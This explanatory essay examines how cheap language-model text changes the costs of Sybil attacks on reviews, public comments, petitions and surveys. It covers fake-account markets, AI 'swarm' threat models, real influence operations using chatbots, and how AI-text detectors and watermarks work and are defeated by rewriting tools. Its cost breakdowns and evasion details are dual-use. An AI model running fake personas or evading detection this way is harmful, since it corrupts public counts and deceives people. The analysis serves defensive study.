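# Cheap text generation and the economics of Sybil attacks on online trust

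## What is a Sybil attack, and why do online institutions depend on counting separate people?

In a Sybil attack, one actor tries to pass as many independent people or machines in a system where the number of participants matters. Examples include a seller who writes thirty reviews of his own kettle and a lobbying firm that files letters under the names of citizens who never wrote them. Both use fake identities, which are accounts, names or survey respondents that the system counts as separate people although the attacker controls them. A Sybil attack meant to make an organised campaign look like spontaneous public feeling is usually called astroturfing.

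Online shops, governments, pollsters and researchers all run this risk because they treat the number of separate voices as evidence. For most of the internet's history, a person had to write the words for each voice. Language models, the AI systems that power chatbots, now write them for almost nothing, so an old problem in computer security has become a practical worry for anyone who counts opinions.

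### Douceur's result

The term comes from *The Sybil Attack*, a short 2002 paper by John Douceur of Microsoft Research on peer-to-peer systems, in which computers owned by strangers share work without a central server. Brian Zill suggested the name, which recalls a 1973 book about a woman with multiple personalities. Such systems protect themselves by storing the same file or running the same calculation on several machines, on the assumption that most of them are honest. That protection fails if the several machines are really one machine using several names.

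Douceur distinguishes an entity, the actual party, from an identity, the name under which that party appears. Members of a network see only identities. His central result is that a system cannot guarantee that each identity belongs to a different party without a trusted authority to certify it, except under assumptions that no large system meets.

He reaches this conclusion by asking how a member could learn about a stranger. Without a trusted agency, a member can only test the stranger directly or rely on what other members report. A direct test has to involve something one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard computing puzzles in the time a single machine needs for one. But participants' resources differ, so if the attacker has 500 times the computing power of the weakest honest member, and the test is easy enough for that member to pass, the attacker can pass it under 500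 names. The system must also test everybody at the same moment, or the attacker can reuse the same machine to pass under one new name after another, without limit. Vouching is no better, because if a system admits anyone whom, say, five members recommend, an attacker who gets five identities inside can recommend as many more as he likes.

The same reasoning applies loosely to people. A website that asks every new reviewer for a hundred words of text is testing whether they can spend the time and effort. Someone with ten times the usual spare time can pass as ten reviewers. Because websites sign people up one after another, even a patient person with ordinary spare time can pass as any number of reviewers.

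Douceur's "authority" includes more than organizations that formally issue identities. One storage system of the time identified each machine partly by its internet address, and so relied on the body that allocates addresses. Douceur warned that an apparently unrelated change, such as a planned privacy feature for those addresses, could undermine this kind of implicit protection. He rules out a guarantee against Sybil attacks but leaves open how much an attack costs, so a system can still be safe in practice if each extra identity is expensive enough. Researchers have not found an easy way around his result. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers by approach, and about half of them either proposed some form of certification or stated the problem without offering a solution.

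### When a count is evidence

Suppose a good kettle pleases 80 percent of its buyers and a bad one pleases 40 percent, and a shopper is looking at a kettle with ten reviews, all favourable. A favourable review from a real customer is twice as likely if the kettle is good, so each one doubles the odds that it is good. Ten such reviews from different customers multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024. If the seller wrote all ten, the odds don't change, because he would have written the same reviews for a bad kettle.

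The shopper usually does not know which case she is in, and even a small chance of fakery makes the reviews much weaker evidence. If there is a 1 percent chance that the seller wrote all ten reviews, whatever the quality of the kettle, they multiply the odds that the kettle is good by about 11 instead of 1,024. At a 10 percent chance the factor is about 2, roughly what a single review from a known customer would give. Ten honest buyers of a bad kettle would almost never all be pleased, so when a bad kettle does have ten glowing reviews, fakery is by far the most likely explanation. Honest reviewers therefore lose most of their influence even while fakes are still uncommon.

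The example rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. If each member of a group is right more often than wrong, and the members' errors are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares the members' votes to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. If each member is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. If one of these people casts all 101 votes, the majority is right only 60 percent of the time.

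Real crowds never fully meet Condorcet's condition. According to the encyclopedia, even people who never speak to each other read the same newspapers and see the same misleading evidence, so they tend to make the same mistakes. A hundred honest voices usually provide less evidence than a hundred independent ones. A Sybil attack is the extreme case, in which a single source decides in advance what all the voices will say.

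Independence in this strict sense matters when a count is supposed to establish a fact, such as whether a kettle works. Petitions and opinion polls instead measure how many people want something. If 100,000 people sign a petition because they all read the same article, their signatures are not independent, but they still show that 100,000 people want what it asks for. A petition only needs its signers to be distinct people who mean what they sign. A Sybil attack makes both kinds of count unreliable because it passes off one person as many.

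Readers are poor at correcting for repeated claims that come from the same source. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, gave 240 people mock news articles on whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles citing four different experts, another read four citing the same expert, and a third read only one optimistic article. Everyone also read one pessimistic article. On a 100-point scale, the readers of four experts were 15 points more confident in the improvement than the readers of one optimistic article. The readers whose four articles shared an expert were 13 points more confident, although participants were generally good at recalling which experts the articles had cited. Their extra confidence could be justified if four journalists had each checked the expert's claim, so the researchers repeated the test with essays by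 students, who could not have checked anything. The gap between the four-source and one-source groups was one point.

*Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, a later study, qualifies this finding. In two experiments with a mock social media feed, people showed the same indifference when they saw only a few supporting claims, but independent sources gained influence as the number of claims grew. So people can discount a repeated source to some extent when they can see the repetition, but a Sybil attacker hides it.

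### What five institutions read from numbers

Product ratings are the simplest case. Shoppers treat the average score as the opinion of many unconnected buyers who have tried the product, and they use the number of ratings to judge how far to trust that average. Sellers gain from faking ratings, whether to praise their own goods or to criticize a rival's.

When a US agency drafts a rule, it invites written comments from the public, often for only 30 days, to find facts and objections it has missed. The EPA, the federal environmental regulator, tells commenters that the process "is not a vote" and that one well-supported letter may outweigh a thousand form letters. But it also says that public support or opposition may help guide important policies, so the number of people on each side still carries some weight. Companies and lobbies with money at stake have the strongest reason to inflate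 that number.

Some official petitions earn a response once they collect enough signatures. According to the UK Government and Parliament's *How petitions work*, 10,000 signatures on the official site bring a government response, and Parliament almost always debates petitions that reach 100,000. The European Union's version requires a million signatures within a year, with minimums in at least seven countries (European Citizens' Initiative Forum, 2026). With thresholds like these, a UK campaign stuck at 98,000 names could probably get a debate by adding 2,000 fake ones. Campaigners and political actors benefit from such fraud, and they need not live in the country concerned.

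An opinion poll infers the views of millions from perhaps a thousand answers. In a US poll of that size, each respondent represents roughly a quarter of a million adults, and fifty fakes who all answer alike can move a result by up to five points. A political actor might want that, but the more common motive is money, since many polls use opt-in panels, whose members sign themselves up and usually receive a small reward per survey. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* of May 2026 gives a hypothetical in which five automated accounts, each completing 200 surveys a day at a dollar apiece, would earn $30,000 a month. Pew itself uses a probability panel, whose members researchers pick at random from home addresses, and a cheat with a single account there could expect about $22. People who fake answers for the reward don't care about the poll's result, but they still distort it.

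Universities and companies hire research panels, which are pools of people, to reach particular groups, such as patients with a given illness. Researchers count each completed questionnaire as one such person. Both the supplier of the answers and the person who gives them can profit from faking. Between 2014 and early 2025, two market research firms billed clients more than $10 million for work that included invented answers, according to *Third Man Pleads Guilty*, a March 2026 statement by the US Attorney's Office in New Hampshire. Recruits took small fees to pose as genuine respondents. In June 2026, a journal retracted a study of social media support for young adults with cancer because its authors no longer trusted the data. Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a 'gut punch' for researchers* (2026) also describes a psychologist, David Victorson, who discarded an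 entire data set on mindfulness and collected it again because neither he nor the FBI agent on the case could tell which answers were real. His main findings held up.

### Why honest newcomers pay

Ratings and reputations have a further weakness. If people can easily create a new name, anyone with a bad record can drop the old one and start clean. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*, analysed how much cooperation a community can sustain when its members can do this, a practice later writers call whitewashing.

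Their model is a repeated game. In each round the players meet in random pairs, and each player either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators earn 1 point each, a cheat who meets a cooperator takes 2 and leaves the other with −1, and two cheats get nothing. Some players leave after every round and new ones replace them. When names are permanent, everyone can cooperate because a known cheat will be punished in the next round. If players can get new names for free, a cheat can avoid punishment by taking the 2 points and returning as a stranger. The community could instead threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any offence, but then a single accident, such as a mistyped key, would end cooperation for everyone.

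A convention that newcomers "pay their dues" does work. Newcomers cooperate with established players, who are allowed to cheat them some of the time. In a large group with few mistakes, if a tenth of the players leave each round, the established player has to cheat in about 58 percent of these meetings. A player who cheats and starts over then loses as much as the cheating gained. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does significantly better. The average loss is only about 5 percent of what full cooperation would yield, but it rises to about 14 percent if a quarter of the players leave each round. The loss falls mainly on people who have done nothing wrong, since nobody can tell a true newcomer from a returning cheat.

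Real communities had already adopted the same practice. Sellers on the auction site eBay would ship goods immediately to established buyers but might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear. Among people trading *Magic* playing cards, those without a reputation had to send their cards first. In an online support group for parents of premature babies, a girl who said she was 15 deceived the group for months. The group then began to verify that its members really were such parents, and the suspicion drove some newcomers away.

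The model covers one person who uses names in succession, whereas a Sybil attacker uses many at once, but free names cause both problems. It also assumes that people stay long enough to earn back their dues. That suits an auction site better than a petition or a comment file, where most people take part only once. Friedman and Resnick found that an entry fee high enough to deter rich cheats would shut out poor but honest players. They preferred a trusted intermediary who would issue each person exactly one pseudonym per community without learning which one it was. This keeps people anonymous, but it depends on a central authority, as Douceur's result implies.

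### Expense as the old protection

Most websites never set up such an authority, and for a long time most of them could manage without one because fake personas took time and effort to create. Douceur's paper opens with a remark from Judith Donath, a scholar of online communities, that one can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". The survey fraud ran for a decade, but somebody had to find, instruct and pay the recruits who carried it out. A forger who wanted to send an agency a thousand letters needed either many writers or one text used many times, and officials could easily recognise copied letters as a single argument and weigh them accordingly.

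Nobody designed that choice between paying writers and leaving traces as a defence. Like the address allocation in Douceur's storage system, its protection was a side effect, which a change made for other reasons could remove. Language models are such a change. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) describes producing plausible text as "nearly free", and one person with one program can now produce a thousand letters, each worded differently. The forger still has to get each letter counted as coming from a different person, which can require an account and a history and carry some risk of getting caught.

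## Which costs of a fake person have fallen, and which have not?

Written as a sum, the forger's full bill is

total cost = F + n × (t + o + a + h) + P

where n is the number of fake identities. F is the fixed set-up, which the attacker pays once: learning how the institution counts, writing software, drafting instructions for the model. The four terms in brackets recur with every identity. Text, t, is the price of the words. Operation, o, is the labour or computing that it takes to log in, fill in forms, answer replies and remember who each persona is supposed to be. Account, a, covers what an institution demands before it admits a new name, such as an email address or a confirmed phone number. History, h, covers what makes an admitted name carry weight, such as age, followers or past purchases. P is the expected penalty, meaning the chance of getting caught multiplied by the loss that follows,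 which may be a fine or just the money already spent on the accounts.

An attack is worthwhile when this total is less than the value of the extra count to the attacker, which depends on the counting rule. A campaign that needs 2,000 more names to force a parliamentary debate gains almost nothing until it has all of them. A seller gains a little from each extra review, and less as the rating nears five stars. A paid survey panel rewards each completed questionnaire separately, so fraud is profitable once filling one in costs less than the reward of about a dollar.

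### Text and operation

Language model vendors charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and 300 words of English come to about 400 tokens. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in its GPT-6 family, at $0.50 per million output tokens, and the much stronger GPT-6 Astra at $50. A 300-word letter therefore costs a fiftieth of a cent from Luna and two cents from Astra, plus a little for the instructions. A model that drafts at length before it answers may use several times as many tokens, but the letter would still cost only cents.

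These prices have mostly been falling. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the output price of the previous Luna model from $6.00 to $1.20 per million tokens, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on its developer forum. But prices can also rise. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists an introductory price of $3.75 for Gemini 3.8 Flash until the end of 2026 and $7.50 after that. At either price a letter costs less than a third of a cent. A person earning $10 an hour who spends twenty minutes on the same letter costs $3.33, more than 160 times the price from Astra and more than 16,000 times the price from Luna.

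Fake people have also become cheaper to run. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest round of a yearly experiment for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, in which researchers buy fake engagement for their own harmless posts. This time they also connected a language model, an image generator and commercial scheduling software. Once configured, the system wrote and published posts without human help on all seven platforms in the test. An attacker with such a system pays somewhat more at the start and almost nothing for each further post.

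Attackers still have to pay wages for jobs that need a person. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examines an online marketplace where AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them act, can hire people for errands. The median offer was $1 per worker for manipulating social media, $13 for fraud involving accounts and credentials, and $60 an hour for impersonating someone. These medians come from only five, eight and four advertisements respectively, so they are rough. The order makes sense, though, because models help less with a task the closer it comes to proving that a particular human exists.

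### The price of an account

Most platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account. Businesses with thousands of SIM cards or virtual numbers openly sell the service of receiving these codes for other people. Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, published in *Science*, used the price of one such confirmation to gauge how cheap fake accounts are. Their Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) tracks the market daily. They identified seventeen vendors and kept the ten with the most web traffic, four of which supply the index at any one time. A script collects the price and the number of confirmations in stock for each combination of platform and country. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the average gives more weight to offers with more stock, and the index covers 546 platforms and 198 regions.

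The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. A confirmation cost about $0.08 for Meta, Grindr and Shopify, $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.11 for TikTok and LinkedIn, and $0.12 for Amazon. Telegram, at $0.89, and WhatsApp, at $1.02, cost far more. Prices varied even more between countries. The average across platforms was $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK and $0.26 in the US, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. The researchers attribute the high prices in Australia and Japan to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo ID.

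These are asking prices, and a confirmation does not always produce an account. When the team tried to open fake US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's confirmations worked 21 percent of the time and another's over 90 percent. If the buyer pays for failures, a ten-cent confirmation that works 21 percent of the time costs about 48 cents per account opened. Much of the difference in success rates comes from the type of phone number. Virtual numbers often carry data that identifies them as a business service, and many platforms block them, while a number on a physical SIM from an ordinary phone company looks like any other customer's.

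The team also looked at prices on eight large platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections, held between summer 2024 and summer 2025. Prices rose an average of 12 percent on Telegram and 15 percent on WhatsApp, but showed no link with elections on Facebook or Instagram. This pattern fits how the platforms work. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so someone who wants to pass as a local voter needs a local number, whereas a Facebook account registered in one country can post about another's election without most users noticing. The buyers cannot be identified from the prices, though, and Dek suspects that state actors often use their own infrastructure, which would not show up in this market.

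Ready-made accounts are also for sale. In the NATO centre's 2025 experiment, they cost between 0.8 euro cents on Instagram and 71.5 cents on the Russian network VKontakte. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that prices had risen on every platform since 2024, which they take partly as a sign that platforms are making accounts harder to create. The researchers' own software could open accounts automatically on four of the seven platforms, while Facebook and Bluesky suspended such accounts at once. An email address costs almost nothing. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (2025), a paper on corrupting statistics with fake users, puts the price of one bought in bulk at between $0.004 and $0.03.

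Accounts are therefore cheap in many places, but their price has not fallen the way the price of text has, and it depends on factors that have little to do with language models. Governments can change the price of accounts. The UK banned SIM farms in April 2025, the first country in Europe to do so. After Russia outlawed registering accounts on behalf of third parties, vendors suspended sales of Russian numbers in September 2025 but kept selling numbers from other countries.

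### History, and the risk of losing it

An account that people already follow costs far more than a new one. *Chameleon Channels* (2025), a study of YouTube accounts that buyers repurposed for deception, counted 25,404 social media accounts for sale on one marketplace, at asking prices totaling $366.7 million. The 4,641 YouTube channels among them had 823 million subscribers and were listed for $160.4 million, or about $195 per thousand subscribers. An earlier study priced a thousand fake subscribers at $16.52. Some sellers ask for unrealistic sums (sixteen listings exceeded $1 million), so the average asking price overstates what buyers pay. The average price in the 1,590 sales that disclosed an amount was about $730.

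A buyer at these prices wants one influential account. Someone who needs a thousand equal accounts needs only a modest history for each, which mainly takes time to build. A year-old account takes a year to make. An attacker can age thousands of accounts at once while software posts trivia from each, so the wait costs little money, but it rules out a quick response to something like a 30-day comment period. The dues that Friedman and Resnick found honest newcomers paying are a similar burden, and language models reduce it only where a reputation consists of writing.

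The risk of losing accounts has grown. Five weeks after the purchases in the NATO centre's experiment, platforms had removed an average of 50.4 percent of the accounts that delivered the fake engagement, up from 13 percent in 2024. The rate ranged from 4 percent on TikTok to 96 percent on VKontakte, and was 82 percent on X. If a share q of fake accounts disappears before anyone counts them, each survivor costs 1/(1 − q) times as much, or about double at the average rate and between five and six times as much on X. X accounts cost 1.3 euro cents each, so a surviving one still costs only about seven cents.

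The timing of account removal matters as much as the removal rate. VKontakte removed nearly all of the fake accounts, yet about 70 percent of the fake engagement was still online after four weeks. Similarly, removing an account does not reverse a sale its fake review has already produced or a payment it has already received for a survey answer.

### What free text does to the total

If writing made up a share s of the cost per identity, making text free multiplies that cost by (1 − s). The cost halves if s is one half and falls to a hundredth if s is 99 percent. The saving therefore depends on how much of the old cost was writing, which varies a great deal between institutions.

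The table gives these costs for three kinds of fake entry. It assumes labour at $10 an hour, with twenty minutes to write a letter, five to write a short review and one to submit either. The form and the petition require an email address, and the shop requires a confirmed phone number. The seller buys his own kettle through the shop so that the review counts as a real customer's. He gets most of the price back but loses $10 in fees and postage. The table leaves out set-up costs and penalties.

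| Cost per fake identity | Letter through a comment form | Review that needs a purchase | Petition signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | $3.33 | $0.83 | $0 |
| Operation | $0.17 | $0.17 | $0.17 |
| Account | $0.03 | $0.12 | $0.03 |
| History (purchase) | $0 | $10.00 | $0 |
| Total | $3.53 | $11.12 | $0.20 |
| Share of text, s | 94% | 7% | 0% |
| Total with free text | $0.20 | $10.29 | $0.20 |
| Identities for $1,000, before and after | 283 → 5,000 | 90 → 97 | 5,000 → 5,000 |

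Flooding a comment form becomes almost eighteen times cheaper, because the form had little protection apart from the work of writing. The cost of a fake review hardly changes. A fake petition signature has always cost as little as a fake comment does now, because signing requires no writing. If AI agents also take over the minute of form-filling, the cost of a comment or a signature drops to about three cents, while a review still costs more than $10.

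The price of short social media comments also had little room to fall. In 2022, according to the University of Cambridge, ten euros already bought about 200 of them, including the account and the posting. In the NATO centre's 2025 experiment, €121 bought 17,442, or 0.7 cents each, partly because sellers delivered over three times the number ordered on Instagram. Language models reduce the cost of a fake person most where an institution asks for long, specific writing and little else.

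The formula includes the full cost of an account for every identity, but one SIM card can pass phone checks for several accounts. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much this saves. Suppose a shared resource costs K and serves up to m identities, each of which also has costs c of its own. Then g identities cost g(K + c) without sharing and K⌈g/m⌉ + gc with sharing, where ⌈g/m⌉ is g/m rounded up to a whole number.

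In 2013 and 2014, the last period for which a single source gives all the prices, a single-use phone confirmation cost $0.14. A SIM card at the top of the price range cost $0.42 and served at least five accounts, and an email address with a solved CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell humans from machines) cost about half a cent. Sixty accounts cost $8.74 with separate confirmations and $5.38 with twelve shared SIM cards, so a platform that assumed one number per account would have overestimated the attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6. With the cheapest SIM cards, the factor was 4.3.

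If every account in this example also needs a $3.33 text, sharing SIM cards lowers the cost per account by less than 2 percent, and an attacker might not bother. Once the text is free, sharing them saves 38 percent. Raising the price of a confirmation does not help in this case, because the attacker buys SIM cards and only the honest person with one account pays more. Maleki and colleagues calculate that a limit of three accounts per number would eliminate the saving without charging that person anything, though it would inconvenience people with good reasons for keeping several accounts on one phone.

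### When the copies stop matching

Cheap text also lowers the expected penalty, because it removes a clue that used to link fake accounts. Investigators look for accounts that behave too similarly to belong to different people, and copied wording was the most obvious similarity. Suppose a platform has an independent 1 percent chance of catching each of 100 fake accounts. If they all post the same text, catching one exposes the rest, and the chance of losing the whole set is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. If nothing links them, the attacker loses one account on average.

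Models can also keep personas distinct over time. A person who runs fifty of them has to remember which one is a nurse in Leeds with two sons, and will eventually make a mistake. A program can keep a file on each persona and feed it to the model before every post. But accounts can still be linked through phone numbers, devices, payments and the hours at which they are active. Sharing SIM cards between accounts saves money, but it also gives the platform a way to group those accounts.

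In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal in varied words, adapt to reactions as they happen, need little human oversight and work across platforms. During the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute these limits to the cost and slowness of human operators, which AI could overcome. One adversary could then run thousands of personas, test many versions of a message, and create the appearance of agreement in several communities at once. This false consensus could be persuasive because people judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think, and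 hard to spot because detectors rely on accounts behaving alike.

The authors separate what has happened from what they expect. The documented cases are deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and networks of fabricated news sites. One of these networks, the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, copies the same articles across hundreds of domains, apparently so that AI developers' web crawlers will collect them. None of these cases meets the definition of a swarm, and the authors describe their claims about harm to democracy as conditional. They also accept that defenders have trouble telling a swarm from a genuine movement, which can be sudden and coordinated too. They want detection to raise the cost of attacks and don't promise that it will stop them all.

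Their reading of 2016 is open to doubt. If most of the Russian posts reached only a small group of users, the operation may have lacked an audience rather than labour, and a thousand automated personas with no followers would have the same problem. How dangerous swarms are on social media depends heavily on whether the bottleneck was producing posts or distributing them.

### What investigators have found in real operations

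The best public evidence on that point comes from companies that catch the operators. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a user connected to the Russian network Rybar who generated seven tweets with a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, each posted from a different account. One, from an account with over 600,000 followers, was viewed more than 150,000 times. Another, from an account with 827 followers, was viewed 57 times. Six tweets are a small sample, but the comparison is unusually clean because the same model wrote them all at the same moment. The difference in views came from the accounts' audiences rather than the text, which cost next to nothing to generate.

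Much of the work was still manual. Another user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on covert campaigns against dissidents and foreign politicians. One report described 300 operators working in a single province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere, thousands of accounts, and trials of AI models on the teams' own computers. Platforms removed almost 200 accounts from a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi in its first few days. One unit counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of those posts received more than 300 shares or comments. These numbers come from the operators' paperwork, which OpenAI could only partly check, but officials have little reason to understate their success.

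A smaller campaign defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. People who appeared to be in Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and elsewhere generated articles and comments in Argentinian Spanish and posted them through fake news pages and a range of accounts. The instructions required 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress updates, much as a human troll farm would have done ten years earlier. Most Facebook posts drew fewer than ten reactions. A pro-Russian operation in Africa still needed an account with a history, even though it could generate text for free. It had apparently taken over a Facebook page called "Farmtown5" and renamed it "Kenya Watchtower".

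Some operations have gone further with automation. A romance scam aimed at Indonesian men used a flirtatious chatbot for first contact, then passed the victims to a mixture of software and human staff. The University of Cambridge mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues include an analysis by Cyabra, a company that sells fake-account detection, which compared bots from 2018 to 2023 with those of 2024 and 2025. The older bots used uniform language and interacted mostly with each other. The newer ones wrote comments to suit the conversation and placed them under posts by journalists and influencers, who already had audiences. Among 3,622 profiles that discussed the Russian drone incursion into Poland in September 2025, Cyabra classed 22 percent as fake. Its own analysts did the checking, and such estimates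 become less certain as fake accounts blend in better.

All of this evidence is biased towards clumsy operations. OpenAI can observe only people who use its models, so it cannot detect an attacker who runs a downloaded model on private machines. A swarm that worked as Schroeder and colleagues describe would be among the last operations to appear in a threat report.

The operators in these cases also needed people to read their posts, and most of their campaigns failed because too few did. Comment forms, petitions and survey panels count each accepted entry once, however many followers the respondent has, so the difficulty of attracting readers does not protect them from fake entries.

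## Can fake voices still be recognised by reading the text?

Copied wording no longer gives fake letters and reviews away, but people, chatbots or specialised software might still notice that a machine wrote them.

### People and chatbots as judges

In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested people and chatbots on the same 50 product reviews. Half were genuine Amazon reviews of home and kitchen goods. OpenAI's o1 model wrote the other half from product details, following instructions based on how real customers write. The 288 human participants, who were representative of UK adults in age, sex and ethnicity, saw the reviews one at a time and marked each as real or fake.

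Participants judging whether reviews were genuine or fake were right 50.8 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. They accepted 65.8 percent of the genuine reviews and 64.2 percent of the fakes, so they could barely tell the two apart. They overestimated their accuracy, and the confident ones were no more accurate than the rest. Education and experience with chatbots made no difference, though younger people did slightly better.

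The researchers then gave the task to seven models that ranked near the top of a public leaderboard in March 2025, three times per review. Accuracy ranged from 36 to 50 percent. Most of the models labelled nearly every review real. Grok-3 labelled all of them real, and o1 identified a fake it had written only once in 75 attempts. On average the models caught 9 percent of the fakes, compared with 36 percent for people, but the models also rejected fewer genuine reviews.

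People and models made different mistakes. People distrusted praise, so they caught many fake positive reviews but also rejected many genuine ones and let fake complaints through. A seller can therefore smear a rival more easily than he can promote his own product with fake reviews. The models were more likely to classify a review as genuine the longer it was, whether or not a customer had written it.

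These patterns come from only 25 reviews of each kind, and one model wrote all the fakes. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) suggests that newer models may judge much better. Some people do better too. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) cite research in which experts on AI reliably spotted AI writing, but note that experts cannot read everything that needs screening.

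### How detection software works

A detector scores each text, and its user chooses the threshold above which to treat a text as AI-written. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human writing. The share of human texts flagged is the false-positive rate.

Some detectors score a text by how predictable its words are. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and usually picking one of the likelier ones. The detector runs the text through a model and records the probability of each word. For N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the text's perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). If every word has a probability of one in eight, the perplexity is 8, as if the writer had chosen each word from eight equally likely options.

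AI text usually has lower perplexity than human text, but stock phrases lower perplexity for any writer and unusual subjects raise it. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) lists two refinements. Binoculars divides the perplexity by a measure of how surprising another model's predictions would be at the same points, which corrects for unusual subjects. DetectGPT rewords the text slightly and checks whether this makes it less probable, since a model's own wording tends to be more probable than close alternatives.

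Other detectors are neural networks trained on a large number of human and AI texts to tell the two apart. The research group Epoch AI, which tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial products, puts Pangram and Originality.ai in this class. Pangram's developers also search for human texts that their network wrongly flags and retrain it on those. GPTZero relies on perplexity and on how much it varies within a text.

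### Error rates in independent tests

These detectors rarely fail on long texts that a model wrote from a basic prompt. Epoch AI collected 495 passages of about 500 words, published before 2022 by 99 established authors, and had three leading models write on a range of topics. The detectors made three mistakes in 891 verdicts on AI text from a basic prompt. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages as AI, while Originality.ai flagged 19 (3.8 percent), most of them fiction. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a smaller check in which Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human and all 200 AI texts.

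Detectors do worse when the AI text is less typical. When the models in Epoch AI's test read five passages by an author and then imitated the style, the detectors missed 10 to 18 percent of the imitations, and at least 24 percent of the scientific ones. University of Florida researchers (2026) also concluded that commercial detectors are "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts".

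Length matters most for reviews. A score averaged over many words varies less than one averaged over a few. If the words were independent, scores for human texts would spread √10, or about 3.2, times as widely at 20 tokens as at 200. A threshold that wrongly flags 1 percent of human passages at 200 tokens would flag about 23 percent at 20. Real words are not independent, and *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) notes that for some detectors the typical score also shifts with length, so that they miss short AI texts instead.

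Tests on real texts also show that detectors can struggle with short ones. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, found that Binoculars caught 62 percent of AI texts of one to ten words but also flagged 35 percent of human ones. Above 50 words it was nearly perfect. On Amazon reviews of under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9 percent of human-written reviews and GPTZero 3.0 percent, while Originality.ai gave no score for some of the short texts. Meng and colleagues found an average length of 30 words in a sample of 1,000 Amazon reviews.

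Rewriting is the other main weakness of detectors. Several companies sell software that rephrases AI text so that detectors will pass it. Jabarian and Imas ran all their AI passages through one such tool in 2025. GPTZero then missed about half or more in most categories and Originality.ai missed up to 21 percent, but Pangram still caught nearly everything. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used a different tool on AI versions of 642 scientific abstracts, and both Pangram and GPTZero missed more than 96 percent. A detector's success against one rewriting tool is therefore poor evidence that it will succeed against another. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the rewritten abstracts still made sense, and some may have been useless as science, though fake product reviews can lose more of their meaning and still be usable.

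### Watermarks

A developer can watermark text as the model writes it, so that nobody has to guess later whether it was machine-written. In a common design, software uses a secret key to split the vocabulary into two halves, differently at each word, and nudges the model towards one half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count how often the text uses words from the favoured half. In ordinary text, the figure is about 50 percent.

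Suppose the nudge raises the share of favoured tokens to 65 percent. A 300-word letter has about 400 tokens, so about 260 will be favoured, compared with 200 by chance. Only about one unmarked letter in a billion would contain 260 or more. A 30-word review has about 40 tokens, of which about 26 will be favoured, and about 4 percent of unmarked reviews contain at least that many by chance. For this reason, Meng and colleagues doubt that current watermarks can work on reviews.

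Watermarks also cover only some models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a watermark as the model picks each word, but someone who downloads a model can run it with software that leaves the watermark out. Google's SynthID, for instance, marks content from Google's own AI tools, according to the European Broadcasting Union's EBU Spotlight. An attacker can also have an unmarked model reword a marked text, which replaces many of the favoured words, and Dolezal and colleagues call text watermarks "easily circumvented". A watermark in a long text is strong evidence that a model wrote it, but the lack of one is almost no evidence that a person did, because a careful forger would avoid models that add watermarks.

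### Why many flags are wrong

When AI text is rare, even a good detector's flags are often wrong. Suppose 3 percent of a million reviews are AI-generated, and a detector catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It flags 28,500 of the 30,000 AI reviews and 9,700 of the 970,000 human ones, so about 75 percent of its flags are right. If only 0.5 percent of the reviews are AI-generated, it flags 4,750 of them along with 9,950 human ones, and about a third of its flags are right. A flag multiplies the odds of AI authorship by 95 in both cases, but the starting odds are much lower in the second.

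The table repeats the calculation with the error rates that Jabarian and Imas measured on Amazon reviews. The miss rates are averages over the four language models that wrote the AI versions. RoBERTa is a free classifier trained on text from GPT-2, a 2019 model.

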